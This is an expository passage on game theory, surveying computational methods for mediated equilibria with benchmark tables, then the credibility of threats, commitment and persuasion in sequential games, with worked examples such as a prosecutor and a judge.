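For very large games, they use deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error. This method works poorly when payoffs span a wide range, as they do when λ is large, so a second version of the game replaces λ with a target, τ. The deviator either challenges the mediator to earn τ or plays one player's deviation, and payoffs stay between −2 and 2. The computer raises the target if the mediator can meet it and lowers it if not, so about ten games are enough to locate the best payoff to within a thousandth of its range. They tested this on a sequential auction with the mediator as seller, two bidders, four rounds and limited budgets. The resulting rule earned about 1.1, whereas no second-price auction earned more than 1.

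On ordinary game trees, they compared the first version with the linear program on 23 benchmark games, including poker, Liar's Dice and a bridge endgame. Each method had an hour to get within 1 percent of the payoff range. The number of games solved was as follows:

| Equilibrium | Linear program | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| EFCE | 14 | 18 |
| Full certification | 18 | 22 |
| Communication | 12 | 17 |

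Learning was often more than ten times faster as well. The comparison favors learning somewhat, because Zhang and colleagues report its best time over several settings. They also say that the results don't change qualitatively when the tolerance is 0.1 percent, but the results for communication equilibria do change. For those equilibria, the linear program was faster at that tolerance in five of the 12 games it could solve. In one of the five, a smuggling game, it took under two minutes and learning took ten.

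Learning also produces schemes that are only approximately obedient. Zhang and colleagues warn that the mediator's payoff under such a scheme could be far from what it can get when players deviate for any gain, however small, so they used linear programs for their tables of exact payoffs.

### Battleship, smugglers and drivers

Zhang and Sandholm computed the highest total payoff to the players in 11 versions of three two-player games. They used four processor cores and 64 GB of memory, and took the figures for correlated equilibria from the 2022 paper. Zhang and colleagues give the full rules of the games.

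- In Battleship, each player hides a ship that fills one square of a small grid, and the two take turns shooting. Each values her own ship more than her opponent's, so every hit lowers the total.
- In Sheriff, a smuggler loads up to ten illegal items, each worth 5 to him if it gets through. He then offers the sheriff a bribe in each of several rounds, and only the last round's offer and reply count. If the sheriff inspects the cargo, the smuggler pays a fine for any illegal items, and the sheriff compensates him if there are none.
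- In the ridesharing game, chance places two drivers on a small road map. They collect rewards by being first to reach a customer, and get nothing if they arrive together. They see each other only when they are at the same point or at neighbouring points.

The table gives the highest total payoff, with the computing time in brackets.

| Game | EFCE | Full certification | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
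| Battleship, 2×2 grid, 2 shots | −0.525 (0.17 s) | −0.525 (0.06 s) | −0.750 (3.80 s) |
| Battleship, 3×2 grid, 2 shots | −0.317 (5.83 s) | −0.317 (0.28 s) | Out of memory |
| Battleship, 3×2 grid, 3 shots | −0.375 (1 min 55 s) | −0.375 (22.59 s) | Out of memory |
| Sheriff, bribes up to 2, 2 rounds | 9.078 (0.04 s) | 10.000 (0.08 s) | 0.820 (0.85 s) |
| Sheriff, bribes up to 2, 3 rounds | 10.000 (0.65 s) | 10.000 (0.46 s) | 0.820 (1 min 13 s) |
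| Sheriff, bribes up to 3, 3 rounds | 15.000 (2.46 s) | 15.000 (1.78 s) | 0.820 (17 min 7 s) |
| Ridesharing, map 1, 2 steps | 6.010 (0.01 s) | 6.173 (0.01 s) | 6.173 (0.91 s) |
| Ridesharing, map 1, 3 steps | 9.367 (12 min 31 s) | 9.622 (0.16 s) | 9.592 (3 min 9 s) |
| Ridesharing, map 1, 4 steps | Out of memory | 10.500 (2.34 s) | Out of memory |
| Ridesharing, map 2, 2 steps | 7.176 (0.16 s) | 7.594 (0.01 s) | 7.594 (0.90 s) |
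| Ridesharing, map 2, 3 steps | 10.791 (6 min 35 s) | 11.485 (0.19 s) | 11.464 (7 min 43 s) |

(Anyone who consults the original should know that its EFCCE time for the last game, 56 minutes 31 seconds, is probably a slip. The 2022 paper gives 56.31 seconds.)

EFCE and full certification differ only in the mediator's memory. Memory adds nothing to the total in Battleship, and in Sheriff it helps only in the smallest version. In the ridesharing games that both methods could solve, it adds 3 to 6 percent.

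Chance moves probably explain the pattern. Battleship and Sheriff have none, so as long as everyone obeys, the mediator already knows from the plan it drew before play where the ships are and what the smuggler loaded. In these games, memory can help only by revealing that someone disobeyed or stayed silent. In the ridesharing game, the drivers' starting positions are random, so the mediator can't know them from a plan drawn beforehand. A mediator with a memory can use what it knows about one driver's position when it advises the other.

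Poker, where chance deals the cards, fits this explanation. In one version of three-player Leduc poker, Zhang and colleagues found that the mediator could get player 1 at most 0.887 under EFCE and 1.379 under full certification. (The game is zero-sum, so her gain comes from the other two.)

In the smallest Battleship game, memory leaves the best total unchanged but slightly raises the best payoff for player 1 alone, from −0.031 to −0.027.

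Full certification and communication differ only in whether players can lie. Letting them lie lowers the total by at most 0.03 in the ridesharing games, but in Sheriff it lowers the total from 10 or 15 to 0.82. Zhang and Sandholm plotted the payoffs for small Battleship and Sheriff games and found that communication equilibria allow only one pair of payoffs, which is also the only pair that Nash equilibria allow. In those games, then, a mediator that players can lie to doesn't give them any payoffs they couldn't get without it.

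Sheriff looks like a larger version of the password game. The smuggler's early offers cost him nothing, so the mediator can use them as a password that tells the sheriff not to inspect, and give it only to a smuggler who loaded what it recommended. A smuggler who can lie about his cargo gets the password whatever he loaded. This would also explain why a third round of bargaining lets the forgetful mediator do as well as the one that remembers, since the extra round makes the password longer and harder to guess.

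Paying the players can offset the effect of their lying, but a persuader cannot pay them. Zhang and Sandholm also ran versions in which the mediator learns at the end who was honest and can pay the players, and they subtracted the payments from the total. In the smallest Sheriff game, the best total was then 42 under both full certification and communication.

The mediator has no information advantage in any of the columns, so none of them measures persuasion itself. Without private information, imperfect-recall persuasion allows exactly the same outcomes as EFCE, and perfect-recall persuasion allows at least those of full certification. Memory is therefore worth at least the gap between the EFCE and full-certification columns to a persuader who wants to maximize the total. In the last ridesharing game, that gap is 0.694.

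### Why the polynomial method can be the slowest

Theory says that communication equilibria are easy to compute and the best EFCE is hard, yet in the largest Sheriff game the communication equilibrium took over 400 times as long. The number of links in the mediator's decision problem, which Zhang and colleagues report for each game, shows why:

| Game | Positions in the tree | EFCE | Full certification | Communication |
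|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship, 3×2 grid, 2 shots | 23,839 | 503,145 | 317,180 | 4,090,261 |
| Sheriff, bribes up to 3, 3 rounds | 9,648 | 165,859 | 139,851 | 2,425,875 |
| Ridesharing, map 1, 3 steps | 6,274 | 124,453,191 | 19,160 | 1,638,786 |

Under communication, the mediator needs a response to every false story a player could tell, and a player in any position can tell almost any story. The program's size is therefore roughly quadratic in the size of the game, for every game. Finding the best EFCE is NP-hard in general, but it is easy in Battleship and Sheriff because they have two players and no chance moves. In the ridesharing game, the hidden starting positions make the EFCE problem 76 times as large as the communication problem, and the EFCE took longer to compute. Zhang and Sandholm leave open whether a communication equilibrium could have a program of less than quadratic size.

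A persuader with perfect recall avoids this extra computation because it doesn't ask players for reports, so it doesn't have to plan for false ones. Its augmented game is no larger than the one for full certification, since players can't stay silent either. The mediator's private information doesn't enlarge the game, provided the original tree already includes the chance moves the mediator observes. The program still grows with the tree, so a long process may need a promise-form scheme instead.

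## Whether recommendations and threats are credible

The linear programs compute Nash equilibria, which don't require that the other players, or the mediator, would still want to follow the scheme after someone deviates. A scheme can therefore qualify as an equilibrium because of a threat that nobody would carry out. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* gives an extreme example, in which A threatens to destroy the world unless B hands over a dollar. It is a Nash equilibrium for B to pay and for A to leave the world alone, because A never has to act on her threat.

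### Threats that players would not carry out

Solan's two-stage game relies on a threat of this kind. The threat deters player 1 from disobeying only if player 2 would punish her by playing R at the second stage, which lowers his payoff by 1. Nobody moves after him, so he has no reason to choose R. If player 1 expects L, she plays B whatever the mediator recommends, because B gives her 3 instead of 1. Without R at the second stage, no mediator can do better than the ordinary correlated equilibrium, which gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and player 2 a payoff of 0.

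The threat in the T and B game is more credible. If the mediator recommends R to player 2, the beliefs that make R his best reply are consistent with everything he has seen, so player 1 can still get 5/2.

Sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982, makes this distinction precise. It consists of a strategy and a set of beliefs for each player, and it adds two conditions:

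1. At every information set, even one that play should never reach, the player's plan from there on must be optimal given her beliefs about where she is in the tree.
2. Her beliefs must be ones that small mistakes could explain. Take a sequence of strategies, numbered k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, that approaches the equilibrium and gives every action some positive probability. Her belief in position h at information set I must be the limit of Pr_k(h)/Pr_k(I).

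The second condition matters because Bayes's rule gives no answer when something happens that had probability zero.

### A threat that needs an extra message

Sugaya and Wolitzky show that the revelation principle, which always holds for Nash equilibrium, can fail for sequential equilibrium. In their example, the mediator takes an action itself.

1. Player 1 chooses A, B or C.
2. She privately sees a signal, n or p, each equally likely. The mediator then chooses A or B.
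3. The mediator and player 2 learn only whether the two choices differ. Player 2 then decides whether to punish player 1.

Player 1 gets 1 if the choices differ. She loses 1 if player 2 punishes her and 3 if she plays C. Player 2 loses 1 by punishing her unless she played C and saw p, in which case he loses nothing. He is therefore willing to punish only if he is certain that she played C and saw p.

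The goal is for player 1 and the mediator to both choose A half the time and both choose B the other half, with no punishment. This is easy to achieve as a Nash equilibrium. The mediator tosses a coin to decide whether to recommend A or B to player 1, chooses the same option it recommended, and tells player 2 to punish player 1 if the choices differ. If player 1 disobeys, she gains 1 and loses 1.

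In a sequential equilibrium, player 2 must have a reason to punish. The mediator can never recommend C, because player 1 would refuse. Player 1 can therefore play C only by mistake. To find out whether she then saw n or p, the mediator would have to ask her, and she would give whichever answer made punishment less likely. Player 2 would therefore think p no more likely than n and wouldn't punish.

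Sugaya and Wolitzky solve this with one extra message, a "free pass", by which the mediator promises player 1 to ignore her later reports. The mediator never sends it in equilibrium, but player 2 can imagine that it sent one by mistake. Suppose that the mediator sends a pass with probability 1/k, and that player 1 plays C with probability 1/k if she receives one. Suppose also that the mediator breaks its promise with probability 1/k, in which case it recommends punishment if she reports C and p. With a pass, she reports honestly because lying is almost pointless. Without one, she makes each possible mistake with probability only 1/k⁴.

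When player 2 hears "punish", he can explain it by the three mistakes involving a pass, with a probability of about 1/(2k³), or by plain disobedience, with a probability of about 2/k⁴. The first explanation is k/4 times as likely, or 250 times when k is 1,000. In the limit he is certain of it and willing to punish. (Here the mediator could use the otherwise useless recommendation C as the pass, but Sugaya and Wolitzky extend the game so that this trick fails.)

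### Codominated actions

We can find out what is possible without constructing any of these mistakes, using Myerson's concept of a codominated action. Sugaya and Wolitzky define it in plain language: an action is codominated if no belief about what the others know and have done would make it optimal, given that the others will avoid codominated actions later. Player 2's R in the second stage of Solan's game is codominated. In the free-pass game, punishment is not codominated once the choices differ, because it is optimal for a player 2 who is certain of C and p.

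Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that an outcome is possible in sequential equilibrium, under some system of messages, exactly when it arises in a Nash equilibrium with honest reports and obedience in which nobody takes a codominated action, even after a deviation. One extra message per player and period is always enough to support it. To find all such outcomes, one works backwards through the game to identify the codominated actions, deletes them, and computes the communication equilibria of what is left. The last step still uses linear inequalities, so requiring threats to be credible adds a deletion step before the kind of linear program that Zhang and Sandholm use.

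In five classes of games, the ordinary revelation principle holds for sequential equilibrium and the extra message is unnecessary:

- games with one player besides the mediator;
- games where no player can ever be sure that another has deviated (strictly, this is a condition on the equilibrium);
- social learning games, in which each player acts once and cares only about the state and her own action;
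- games of pure adverse selection, in which players make reports but take no actions;
- games of pure moral hazard, in which payoffs add up period by period and depend only on actions, and players' signals reveal something about the latest actions but have no effect on payoffs.

In the first four, every Nash outcome is also a sequential equilibrium outcome, so there is no need to check separately whether threats are credible. With one player, for example, only her own deviation can lead off the equilibrium path, and she can replace a foolish plan for what follows with a sensible one without changing anyone else's incentives. In games of pure moral hazard, which include finitely repeated games with known payoffs, a Nash outcome can still depend on empty threats.

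### Is persuasion safe?

Persuasion generally does not belong in the last class, even when the players have no private information and only act, because their payoffs depend on the state, which the mediator learns and they do not. Nor does a lack of private information rule out empty threats, since they can arise in Solan's game, which has no hidden facts at all.

In many persuasion problems, recommendations and threats are credible for other reasons. The prosecutor faces one judge and the ride-sharing platform faces one driver, so both examples belong to the first class. Adding an indifferent witness makes the judge's case a social learning game. The threat against the defendant's friend works because the judge cannot tell that the friend has stayed silent, which is similar to the reason behind the second class.

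This guarantee does not extend to problems in which several players affect one another. Sugaya and Wolitzky discuss a model by Kremer, Mansour and Perry in which a designer encourages people to try a risky option, such as an unfamiliar route to work. The revelation principle holds there because each commuter cares only about the route and her own choice. Sugaya and Wolitzky warn that it might fail if commuters chose repeatedly and slowed one another down, although the test with codominated actions would still give the right outcomes.

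A mediator with an information advantage avoids the difficulty in the free-pass game, where the free pass is needed only to get an honest answer from player 1. Suppose player 1 has a forced move after seeing n or p, so that the mediator learns her signal and her earlier choice without asking. The mediator can then tell player 2 to punish if she played C and saw p, or if she picked the wrong one of A and B. If slips to C are much more common than slips to the wrong one of A and B, player 2 can be as certain as he needs to be that she played C and saw p, and ordinary recommendations suffice.

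Makris and Renou extend their theorem on information in multistage games to players who must act sensibly after a deviation. They limit the mediator to a "mediation range", which lists the actions it may recommend in each situation, and require players to be willing to obey all of these recommendations. Without this limit, the requirement could not be met, because no player would follow a recommendation to play a strictly dominated action. The resulting sequential Bayes correlated equilibria are the Bayes correlated equilibria in which the mediator never recommends a codominated action.

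They prove that these equilibria give every outcome possible when players receive extra information and play a conditional probability perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In that kind of equilibrium, all the players' beliefs come from one shared system that covers even events of probability zero. It is somewhat more permissive than sequential equilibrium, and Sugaya and Wolitzky had shown that the revelation principle holds for it without exceptions. Makris and Renou prove a similar theorem for weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which is easier to apply but puts almost no limits on what players believe after an event of probability zero.

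All of these results cover sequential games in which play proceeds in common periods. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe the problem as open for game trees in which players cannot agree on what period it is. The results also require that players can attribute a surprise to an error by the mediator. Gerardi and Myerson showed in 2007 that some of the outcomes can become impossible if everyone is sure the mediator never errs, as they might be with a reliable computer program.

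### A mediator that can break its own rule

Sugaya and Wolitzky's mediator has no reason to depart from any rule because it is indifferent to the outcome, whereas a persuader has a stake in the outcome and its rule may require it to act against its own interests.

Suppose the prosecutor privately learns whether the defendant is guilty and can then say whatever he likes. He always sends a message that gives the highest probability of conviction, c. If c is above zero, the judge must be at least 50 percent sure of guilt after every message he sends, which is impossible because her beliefs must average 30 percent. So c is zero, and she acquits everyone.

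A mediator that remembers the witness is in the same position as this prosecutor. Its memory raised the conviction rate from 0 to 60 percent when it could commit, but without commitment the rate is zero whether or not it remembers.

Commitment also supports the threat, used in EFCE and in Gan and colleagues' schemes, to stop advising a player who disobeys. Suppose a judge hears two unrelated cases, and each defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The mediator wants a conviction in the first case and, like the judge, a just verdict in the second. It promises to tell her the truth about the second defendant if she obeys in the first case, and to say nothing if she disobeys. Silence would lower the chance of a just verdict in the second case from 1 to 0.7.

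Because of this threat, the mediator can recommend convicting every guilty defendant in the first case and about 80 percent (39/49) of the innocent ones. When the judge hears "convict", she is only 35 percent sure of guilt. Convicting instead of acquitting lowers her expected payoff by 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3, which equals what she would lose from the mediator's silence, so she obeys. The conviction rate in the first case rises from 60 to 86 percent.

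But if she does disobey, silence also lowers the mediator's payoff in the second case by 0.3, so it would then do better to tell her the truth anyway. If she expects this, the threat won't deter her, and the mediator is back to 60 percent even if it keeps to the rest of its rule.

The mediator loses nothing by carrying out other threats. For example, it keeps the defendant's friend honest by answering silence with a conviction, which it wants anyway. But when a witness wants a conviction, the mediator has to keep them honest by answering silence with an acquittal, which is against its own interests.

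### Persuasion with less commitment

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the receiver knows which investigation the prosecutor ran, that the prosecutor reveals the result, and that he cannot fake it. Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, keep only the last of these assumptions. Their sender runs experiments in private and shows the receiver whichever results it likes. The receiver doesn't know how many experiments the sender was able to run, so she cannot tell whether it is hiding something. Arieli and Stewart give the example of a drug company that submits only some of its trials.

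The sender can provably still get its full-commitment payoff if it can always run at least one experiment and the receiver has a "punishing action". A punishing action is one that is optimal for the receiver under some belief and that, in every state, the sender likes no better than any action the best scheme would lead to. Such an action always exists when the sender ranks actions the same way in every state, as the prosecutor does.

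To apply the construction to the prosecutor, suppose he can run either one or two tests, with equal probability. Each test is always positive for a guilty defendant and is positive for an innocent one 32 percent of the time. He runs as many tests as he can and shows the judge a positive result if he gets one. A second attempt makes a false positive more likely, and overall he can show one for 3/7 of innocent defendants, the same share as under the original rule. Taken at face value, a positive result would make guilt 57 percent likely, but the judge allows for results he may be hiding and lowers this to 50 percent. She still convicts whenever he shows her a positive result, which happens for 60 percent of defendants. If he shows her any other kind of inconclusive evidence, or nothing, she acquits.

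This success depends on the prosecutor always having a test to run. Arieli and Stewart show that a sender of this type gets the full payoff only if the chance of having no experiment is no higher than the chance, in any state, that the original scheme leads to the sender's worst action. Under the prosecutor's rule, a guilty defendant is never acquitted, so his limit is zero. The judge must acquit when he shows nothing, since otherwise he could withhold any unfavorable result. If he has no test in 10 percent of cases, she therefore acquits a tenth of the guilty, and the conviction rate is at most 54 percent, a modest loss compared with the fall to zero when he can say anything. The punishing action matters too. In an example from Arieli and Stewart without one, the sender cannot get its full-commitment payoff.

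These results cover one receiver who acts once, so they don't show that a mediator could keep its promises to several players over a series of moves, where it would also have to carry out threats.

Repeated dealings can replace some of the missing commitment. Arieli and Stewart cite work by Best and Quigley and by Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti in which, under some conditions, a sender that needs to protect its reputation gets at least approximately the persuasion payoff. In *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (2026), the receiver monitors how often the sender uses each message, which gives the sender partial commitment. For example, a judge who heard "guilty" in 80 percent of cases would know that the prosecutor had abandoned his 60 percent rule, even if she never learned who was guilty. The paper shows that every equilibrium payoff of a one-shot model with the corresponding restriction,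 and every average of such payoffs, is possible in the long run, though other payoffs may be possible too. The result covers play over time, but only for one sender and one receiver who repeat the same situation, which is simpler than a general game tree.

### Receivers who are indifferent

The prosecutor's rule works only if the judge convicts when she is indifferent. This matters little in the original example. If the prosecutor recommends convicting 42 percent of innocent defendants instead of 3/7, a recommendation to convict leaves her 50.5 percent sure of guilt, so she strictly prefers to convict, and the conviction rate falls only to 59.4 percent.

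*Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) changes the example so that how the judge breaks ties matters a great deal. The defendant is guilty with probability 0.25, and the judge can impose either life imprisonment or the death penalty, which she considers equally just. The prosecutor gets 1 for a life sentence, 0 for an acquittal and −1 for a death sentence. His usual disclosure rule makes her convict half the time, so he gets 0.5 if she always chooses life. If she always chooses death, he gets −0.5 and would do better to reveal nothing and get 0. His equilibrium payoff can be anything from 0 to 0.5, depending on how she chooses between the two sentences.

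More evidence cannot help him, because no belief makes her strictly prefer life to death. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, the problem disappears if every action that is optimal for the receiver at some belief is the only optimal one at another. The sender's equilibrium payoff is then unique and equals the standard persuasion payoff. Almost all models with finitely many states and actions satisfy this condition. They also show that a unique payoff is robust to slightly imperfect commitment, meaning a small chance that the sender can secretly change the result.

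Their theorem covers one receiver and one message, although part of it extends to public messages to a group. It doesn't cover private advice over several moves, but the same remedy can work there. In the T and B game, for example, player 2 is indifferent after hearing L. If the mediator recommends T to player 1 51 percent of the time instead of 50 percent, player 2 strictly prefers L, and her average payoff falls only from 2.5 to 2.49.

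### Doing without the mediator

If players don't trust a mediator to keep to its rule, they may be able to replace it by talking among themselves. Cryptographers have long studied how a group can compute a result from its members' secrets while revealing only that result. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* applies such methods to players who deviate only when it benefits them. Let n be the number of players and k the size of the largest group that might deviate together. If n > 3k, conversation can reproduce every sequential equilibrium that the players could reach with a mediator and in which no group of up to k players could gain by deviating.

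Four players are therefore enough when only individuals deviate, whereas an earlier result by Gerardi needed five. Seven are enough to guard against pairs who deviate together. These figures assume that messages arrive in fixed rounds. If messages can take arbitrarily long, a player who refuses to speak looks the same as one whose message is late, and the condition becomes n > 4k, where n is the number of players and k is the number who may deviate together. Neither limit can be lowered in general.

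The proof must specify sensible beliefs for players after someone breaks the rules of the conversation. It uses what the paper calls "k-paranoid" beliefs, in which each group of up to k players assumes that any improper messages from outside the group went only to its members. The group therefore believes that everyone else is still following the plan and that it cannot disrupt that plan.

These results concern games in which players talk first and then move once, simultaneously, so they don't show how players could replace a mediator that advises them between the moves of a sequential game. The witness and the judge would also be too few for the results to apply. Players who talk can only pool what they already know, so they cannot replace a persuader whose influence comes from facts that none of them has.
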